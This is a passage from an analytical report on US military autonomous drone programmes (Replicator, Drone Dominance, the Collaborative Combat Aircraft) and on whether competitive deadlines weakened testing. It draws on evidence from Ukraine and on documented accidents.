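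### Whether the rival caused the changes

One way to judge whether a rival caused these changes is to ask which of them would probably have happened without one.

The cut to the test office probably would have happened without competition with China. Hegseth justified it mainly by efficiency, and the Pentagon later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had been involved in its review. That team was also cutting agencies with no military role. The promised savings of $300 million a year equal about 0.4 per cent of the drone money the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2027, so the Pentagon did not need to cut testing to pay for drones. Hegseth did mention rapid deployment, and fear of China may have made him less patient with testers, but the order contains no evidence of this.

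The January memo is more closely linked to rivalry, since Hegseth justifies weaker barriers by citing a race. However, his 30-day deadline follows the release dates of American AI companies, which would still release new models if China stopped its military AI work. The annual review of Directive 3000.09 has a similar origin, because its stated purpose is to keep up with AI.

Project Agincourt responds mainly to drone warfare in Ukraine and elsewhere. Russia's drones may have helped prompt it, but so did Ukraine's, and Ukraine is not a rival of the United States. The targeting doctrine is the only one of these documents that explicitly cites rivals' AI as a reason for more autonomy, but the Joint Staff described the revision as the result of several years of work, based on exercises and wargames as well as forecasts.

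The loss of electronic warfare experts doesn't fit well with the idea that officials mainly wanted to prepare for a war with China, but the pattern of rebuilding fits it better. By January 2026 the space and strategic unit had nine of its earlier 14 posts and the cyber unit nine of ten, while the land unit had only five of 19. Space and cyber would matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. If concern about China did influence these choices, it led the office to protect testing in those fields.

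## Results of programmes built to short deadlines

Memos and staffing tables show how the Pentagon changed its rules, but programmes with fixed delivery dates give better evidence of whether the weapons that reached troops were any worse. Replicator and the Drone Dominance Program each had about two years to deliver. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a larger drone with a longer test record, is a useful comparison. In Ukraine, both armies change their drones even faster, because each side keeps finding ways to stop the other's.

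### Replicator's missed target

Replicator was supposed to field several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025. T.S. Allen, who directed its first phase until that summer, said his team had supplied hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). If "several thousand" means at least 2,000, the programme delivered less than half its target on time, and perhaps only a tenth. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). In Maher (2025), *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, Allen judges the programme more favourably, but his judgement is correct only if a signed contract counts as fielding.

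In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the programme, reported several failures at an exercise in California the month before. An uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies drifted away after its rudder failed. A possible launch tube problem delayed the launch of an Anduril drone. Software on several boats misidentified objects or missed them.

The software errors are the most worrying of these, because an armed boat that mistakes a fishing vessel for a warship could attack it. A rudder can fail on any boat, and a careful crew should delay a launch if it suspects a fault. Coordination had also been a problem in a Pacific exercise the year before, when drones from different makers, connected by Anduril's software, sometimes did not work together well out of the operator's sight.

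The deadline probably contributed to some of these failures. The Journal's sources said that three of the dozen or so systems were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon chose them, and that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which ran the programme, had not rigorously tested systems before buying them. A team with only 24 months has an obvious reason to take both shortcuts. But the sources also said that Navy officers had pushed for hundreds of BlackSea boats without understanding their limits, and that the military kept changing the software, mistakes that a ten-year programme could also make.

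The clearest sign that the deadline led to a worse weapon is the Switchblade, an attack drone costing about $100,000. It had struggled in Ukraine, and an Army intelligence centre suggested that it would be vulnerable to jamming. Its maker, AeroVironment, said it had since developed versions that coped much better. According to the Journal's sources, the Army declined to buy them for Replicator because switching from the older model would have caused delays.

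The California exercise caught faults before the boats were needed in combat, but too late to influence the purchase. Testing earlier would have let the buyer choose another boat, instead of mostly learning what needed repair. The Pentagon declined to give DefenseScoop details about the systems already with troops, so outsiders can't tell whether those systems had similar faults.

Replicator's supporters argue that mishaps are normal in an ambitious programme and that this one took years off the usual buying process. The first claim is reasonable, since an exercise with no failures may have been too easy. But starting early doesn't always save time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes on a rapid purchasing route had begun with technology that needed more development, which delayed delivery.

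After Replicator missed its deadline, the Pentagon moved it to DAWG, the new autonomous warfare group, over concerns that the programme was too slow. DroneXL (2025), a trade news site, reports that the move was meant to speed up progress before 2027, the PLA's readiness date. This gave DAWG a new deadline less than two years away, about as long as Replicator had originally been given.

### How Drone Dominance chooses its drones

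The Drone Dominance Program buys simpler weapons, mostly small one-way attack drones with a first-person view (FPV), which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. In the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, Owen West, the head of DIU, justified the programme by saying that adversaries were expanding their drone forces at an alarming rate and that the United States was developing capabilities "to match these threats", one of the most explicit official references to matching.

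The Pentagon has lowered its target for Drone Dominance since the programme began. FLYING Magazine's *25 Manufacturers to Compete in Pentagon’s $150M Drone Dominance ‘Gauntlet’* gives the original plan as about 340,000 drones for $1.1 billion. In written testimony to the Senate, West (2026) put the goal at more than 200,000 by January 2028. The budget would buy 340,000 drones at about $3,200 each, but only 220,000 at the $5,000 the Pentagon expected to pay in the first round. The goal may therefore be lower because prices are falling more slowly than planned.

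The Pentagon selects the drones in a series of competitions called Gauntlets. In the first, held at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026, about 100 service members flew drones from 25 companies after only two hours of training on each system, according to DroneXL (2026). The operators attacked fixed targets up to about 10.6 kilometres away in the open and up to 2 kilometres away in an urban setting. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* explains that the final score, out of 100, combined performance in both missions with the operators' opinions and an estimate of how many drones the company could make.

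This design has an advantage over a demonstration by the manufacturer, because ordinary troops quickly find out if a drone is hard to use. But a single score can hide important differences, since a company with a large factory could make up for a weaker drone. Six of the 11 winners also scored between 70 and 73, and differences that small could easily be due to wind or to which soldiers flew which drone. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reports that Travis Metz, the programme's manager, told senators that the ranking was a "snapshot" and not a list of the country's best drones.

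The second Gauntlet was harder. In June, 49 companies brought 79 designs, flown by their own pilots, to a qualifying round. The companies that advanced had to deliver 120 drones about two weeks before the final or be disqualified. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* describes this requirement as a pass/fail test of production. The test removes slow manufacturers, but a company that makes 120 faulty drones on time could still pass.

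Troops flew the drones in the final at Fort Carson, Colorado, in August. Part of each run took place after dark, and separate trials exposed the drones to electronic warfare and counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports 1,858 flights by 23 designs from 19 companies. All 11 designs in the long-distance trials reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 kilometres. The drones had probably improved, but the June qualifier had also removed many weaker designs, so comparing the two figures overstates how much any one company improved.

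The 1,858 flights average about 81 per design. If a drone failed on 16 of 81 flights, its true failure rate could be from about 12 to 30 per cent. That is precise enough to tell a very good drone from a very bad one, but not to rank two similar designs. This precision may be enough for a cheap drone with a human pilot, since troops can send another if one fails. A drone that chooses its own targets would need far more flights, because a rare mistake could kill the wrong people.

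The trials also leave out some conditions. Leo Burkardt, an officer who helps run the tests, told companies that jamming is tightly limited on American ranges because air traffic and radio frequency authorities have to approve it. Those limits would not apply to an enemy. The published scoring categories do not include how often a drone hits the wrong object, how well it works after a year in storage, or what happens when hundreds fly near each other. Burkardt said the programme was happy with a "60 percent solution" and would work out the rest later.

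A good result in one round also didn't guarantee a good result in the next. Skycutter, a British company with a Ukrainian partner, won the first Gauntlet by almost 12 points with a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, but came fourth in the long-distance category of the second. Other companies may have improved more, or the new trials may have suited Skycutter's drone less well.

### What the companies delivered

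The 11 winners of the first Gauntlet were supposed to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that more than five months after the competition, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, or 60 per cent. Metz said in June that the Pentagon had ordered 30,000, but the Pentagon's public tracker showed fewer.

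| Company | Score in first Gauntlet | Drones ordered | Deliveries by 25 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skycutter | 99.3 | Up to 2,500 | Incomplete, awaiting inspection |
| Neros | 87.5 | 2,400 | Complete |
| Napatree, later replaced by Perennial | 80.3 | Not settled in March | None listed |
| ModalAI | 77.7 | 2,240 | Incomplete, awaiting inspection |
| Ukrainian Defense Drones | 72.9 | 2,000 | Complete, awaiting inspection |
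| Griffon | 72.0 | 1,920 | Complete |

Roblin thinks the main cause of the delays was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China. Ukrainian and Russian factories can buy cheap Chinese parts, but American law bars the Pentagon from doing so. The programme's managers expected shortages and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to build more parts factories. The delays suggest that a well-funded programme can produce a working design within months but needs longer to build the supply chain.

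The drones awaiting inspection suggest that the programme kept some checks despite its short deadline. Inspectors may have found problems with parts, or the paperwork may have been slow. A late delivery is not evidence that a drone is unsafe, and the Pentagon would have more reason to worry if it had accepted every drone immediately to meet the schedule.

The programme continued to grow despite the delays. It plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that 14,000 of these will come from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial. In November the Pentagon held a smaller contest for reusable drones that drop bombs. Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reports that one of the eight entrants had built its prototype in two and a half weeks.

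### Which of these drones are autonomous

The War Department describes the drones it will buy as "artificial intelligence-enabled", but a drone flown by a human could meet most of the competition's requirements. Automatic target recognition, searching an area without a pilot, and letting one person control several drones could improve a company's chances, but none was required. The number of drones delivered is therefore a poor measure of how much autonomy the Pentagon has fielded.

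| Type | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | Pilot | Pilot | The radio link or video drops out |
| Terminal guidance | Operator | Software | The software loses the target or drifts to another object |
| Autonomous search | Software, within set limits | Software | The software picks the wrong target |

Neros says its Archer AI drone can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected. That makes it semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, so it needs no senior review. Perennial advertises "autonomous engagement", which could fit the second or third row of the table. In a January 2026 test of software from Auterion, another winner of the first Gauntlet, several drones hit separate targets after getting initial guidance from a lead drone. Whether they count as autonomous depends on whether a person had selected each target.

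Jamming gives armies a strong reason to adopt the more autonomous drones further down the table. If an enemy cuts the radio link, a piloted drone is usually lost, while one with terminal guidance can finish its attack. A drone that can also search for targets needs no link. But it also has no operator who might notice that it has mistaken a tractor for a tank, so it needs more testing just as troops become more eager to have it.

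### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies alongside a piloted fighter and takes instructions from its pilot. General Atomics and Anduril have each built a version. On 6 April 2026 a General Atomics aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. The company and the Air Force traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. They changed the software, and flights resumed on 21 May.

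The YFQ-42A has an autopilot, which handles the basics of flying, and separate "mission autonomy" software from other companies, which determines how to carry out a person's instructions (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*). The fault behind the crash was in the autopilot, which General Atomics' president told Aviation Week was a new design (Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The crash is evidence that new software can fail in basic ways, but not that the "AI pilot" made a bad decision.

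The testing worked as intended, since the Air Force found the cause of the crash and corrected it before any pilot had to rely on the drone in combat. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the response supported the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He may be right, but one crash can't show that the trade is a good one. That depends on how many serious faults remain when the aircraft enters service, which nobody knows yet.

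The Air Force has also begun production before finishing its tests. It gave Anduril and General Atomics production contracts in June, a month before Anduril's aircraft fired its first missile and five months before General Atomics' did. Both shots were at digital targets rather than real aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and that both types were due to take part in a large exercise in December. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) gives a later goal of 500 by 2032.

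The overlap would be riskier if the Air Force were buying hundreds of aircraft at once. The April fault needed only a software change, and with two suppliers, the Air Force could keep flying Anduril's aircraft while the other was grounded. Replicator also had more than one supplier, but the California exercise came at the end of its schedule, leaving little time to act on the results.

### The cycle of adaptation in Ukraine

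In Ukraine the main pressure to hurry comes from the enemy's countermeasures. A typical cycle goes like this:

1. Pilots begin losing more drones in one area and notice that the video breaks up at a certain distance.
2. They send recordings and recovered parts to a workshop or directly to the manufacturer.
3. Engineers change a radio frequency, an antenna or the software, and a few units try the new version.
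4. The factory adopts the change if it works.
5. The enemy captures a drone or records its signals and starts working on a response.

The length of the cycle depends on the change. A software change may take days, while a new motor or camera takes longer because the factory first has to find a supplier. Making parts locally helps, and one Ukrainian company now builds 15,000 antennas a day. Renegade, a Danish company whose drones Ukraine uses, updates its designs within days of getting feedback from operators, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said producers in Odesa had told her that new versions come out every two weeks. Burkardt describes a 45-day cycle.

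Fibre-optic drones are an example of the cycle. As jamming improved, Russian units began in 2024 to use drones that trail a thin cable instead of using radio, and Ukraine followed. The cable can't be jammed and gives a clear picture until impact, but it is heavy, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Both sides have also worked on terminal guidance, which steers the drone through the last part of its flight without a cable or radio link.

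Evidence on failure rates is patchy. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian drone team, wrote in June 2025 that 43 per cent of the team's flights had hit the intended target. The figure fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions the team had to turn down because of weather, jamming or technical problems. Conflicting estimates may therefore reflect differences in what was counted.

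Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that terminal guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The higher figure may be overstated, because developers have an interest in high figures and skilled teams may get the new equipment first. All these estimates are also well over a year old and may be out of date, because this war changes quickly.

A low success rate can be acceptable for a cheap drone. If drones cost $500 each and 30 per cent hit their targets, each hit costs about $1,700, far less than most guided missiles.

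### What combat can and cannot test

Combat is a good test for common and obvious failures. If a battery fault affects one flight in 50, a unit flying 50 missions a day will probably see it on the first day. The unit also tests the drone against real jamming, which is hard to reproduce on American ranges. Another month of trials at home might add very little information about such failures.

Rare faults are harder to identify, even with many flights. Inside Unmanned Systems cites a forecast that Ukraine will build seven million drones in 2026. If each flew once, a fault that affected one flight in 100,000 would occur about 70 times. But those cases would be scattered among many models and hundreds of units, and most would look like drones lost to jamming. Testers on a range can record what the software was doing when it failed, but a drone that explodes usually destroys that evidence.

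Civilian harm is even less likely to produce useful feedback. A drone's video normally ends at impact, and the pilot may never learn who else was in the building. People hurt in enemy territory have no way to report the error to the manufacturer. Units also have much less reason to tell engineers about a wrongly chosen car than about a missed tank.

Combat also can't show how a weapon will perform against an enemy it hasn't faced. The Switchblade's trouble in Ukraine shows how much the opponent can matter. Drones that survive Russian jamming might fail against Chinese jamming, or lack the range for the Pacific. A military preparing for several possible wars still needs to test under conditions it hasn't yet faced in combat.

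The US government is trying to copy part of this cycle. West told the Senate that winning companies would improve their drones with military test units every week or month. Shaheen objected that the Gauntlets are six months apart, while adversaries update their drones every week. Frequent changes in peacetime would at least keep factories and engineers in practice, but without an enemy to fight, testers have to guess which changes are improvements.

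### How smaller wars create demand elsewhere

Weapons and ideas from these wars quickly reach countries not fighting in them. Russia bought Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone and used it against Ukraine. An American company then reverse-engineered the Shahed to make the LUCAS drone, which costs about $35,000, and American forces first used it in combat against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Merops interceptor, developed to help Ukraine shoot down Russian attack drones, was rushed to the Middle East the next month. Washington did not need an estimate of China's budget to want either weapon, because it had seen them, or something similar, work in a war.

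Institutions spread in the same way. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan notes that AUTOWARCOM follows separate drone forces created by Ukraine and Russia. He also quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who said in September 2026 that new technology sometimes makes a drone outdated before the army has finished buying it. A planner can take this as a reason to buy faster or to buy fewer of each model.

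The effect on Beijing is harder to document. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and that battlefield use of AI is likely to speed up competition between the great powers. This is a qualitative judgement, with no estimate of the size of the effect.

### Accidents and civilian deaths

To blame an accident on the rushed development of an autonomous system, an investigator has to show that the error came from the software rather than a person, and that more testing would probably have caught it. Few public cases come close to meeting both conditions.

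Responsible Statecraft reports that a software problem caused two autonomous drone boats to collide during a test off California in the summer of 2025. Reuters, which broke the story, said that in another test a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. Its source blamed a mix of software failures and human error. The accidents are well documented, but the explanation relies on an unnamed source, and both happened during tests, which are meant to expose such faults.

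An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026) described the CCA crash as a malfunction of the AI system, but the later review attributed it to the autopilot. The review is much stronger evidence, although the company and the Air Force both had an interest in protecting the programme. A researcher who counted incidents from databases like the OECD's without checking them could overstate the number of AI accidents by including accidents caused by other software.

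The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters there the year before. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack. The case is therefore weak evidence that an autonomous weapon killed someone, and even weaker evidence that poor testing caused such a death.

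The Patriot air-defence system is a more reliable example of friendly fire. In 2003, Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. A British inquiry found several causes, including overly broad rules for recognising an incoming missile. The inquiry could examine the system and question its operators, which outsiders can rarely do. But Patriot was not a new weapon rushed out to match a rival, so the case mainly shows how much access investigators need to establish the cause of a failure with confidence.

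Cheap drones have killed many civilians in Ukraine, often because a pilot chose to attack them. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately targeted civilians in and around Kherson, killing almost 150 people, and called the attacks crimes against humanity. Better testing would not have prevented these deaths, and more reliable drones might have killed more people.

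The Iran war could produce clearer evidence because American forces used newly fielded drones on a large scale. The Pentagon sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 24,000 counter-drone systems to its Middle East command in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). DroneXL reports that LUCAS drones attacked command posts, air defences and missile sites. Neither account includes hit rates, friendly-fire incidents or civilian casualties, so they can't show whether the drones were safe.

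Debris from a destroyed house might show that a LUCAS drone hit it, but not why. An officer might have entered the wrong coordinates, jamming might have pushed the drone off course, or a software error might have misdirected it. Investigators would need the mission plan and the software's records to determine the cause, but the American military holds both and may classify them.

### What programme records cannot settle

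The public record of these programmes is selective. The Air Force announces successful missile shots but told DefenseScoop that it would release only limited details about the December exercise. Replicator's failures became public because insiders, who may have had grievances or wanted money for a different programme, spoke to reporters. Because press releases probably make the programmes look better than they are and leaks may make them look worse, averaging the two would not reveal the true failure rate.

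There are also too few cases to show how often such programmes miss their targets. Replicator missed its delivery target, and so did the first round of Drone Dominance. The Army says it is on track to give every planned division Launched Effects, a family of small drones, by the end of 2026, and Defense Daily reports that it had delivered nearly 1,500 by late November. The CCA programme has not yet reached its main deadline. If the Army meets its target, two of the three programmes will have missed theirs, and the true rate of missed targets could be anywhere from about 10 to 99 per cent.

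The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a similar programme without a deadline. Officials tend to set short deadlines for cheap drones based on commercial technology and longer ones for ships and aircraft. If the cheap drones fail more often, the cause could be the deadline, the price or the new technology. Comparing Replicator with the CCA doesn't separate these causes, because an aircraft worth millions of dollars justifies more careful testing than a small drone, whatever the schedule.

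The Pentagon could use Drone Dominance to learn, at little cost, whether extra testing reduces serious faults. Several companies finish each Gauntlet with nearly equal scores, so the Pentagon could randomly choose half of them for two extra months of testing before delivery. Units would then report faults without knowing which drones had been tested longer. Officials could compare the two groups to estimate how many serious faults the extra testing prevented. If the difference was small, they could shorten testing with more confidence.
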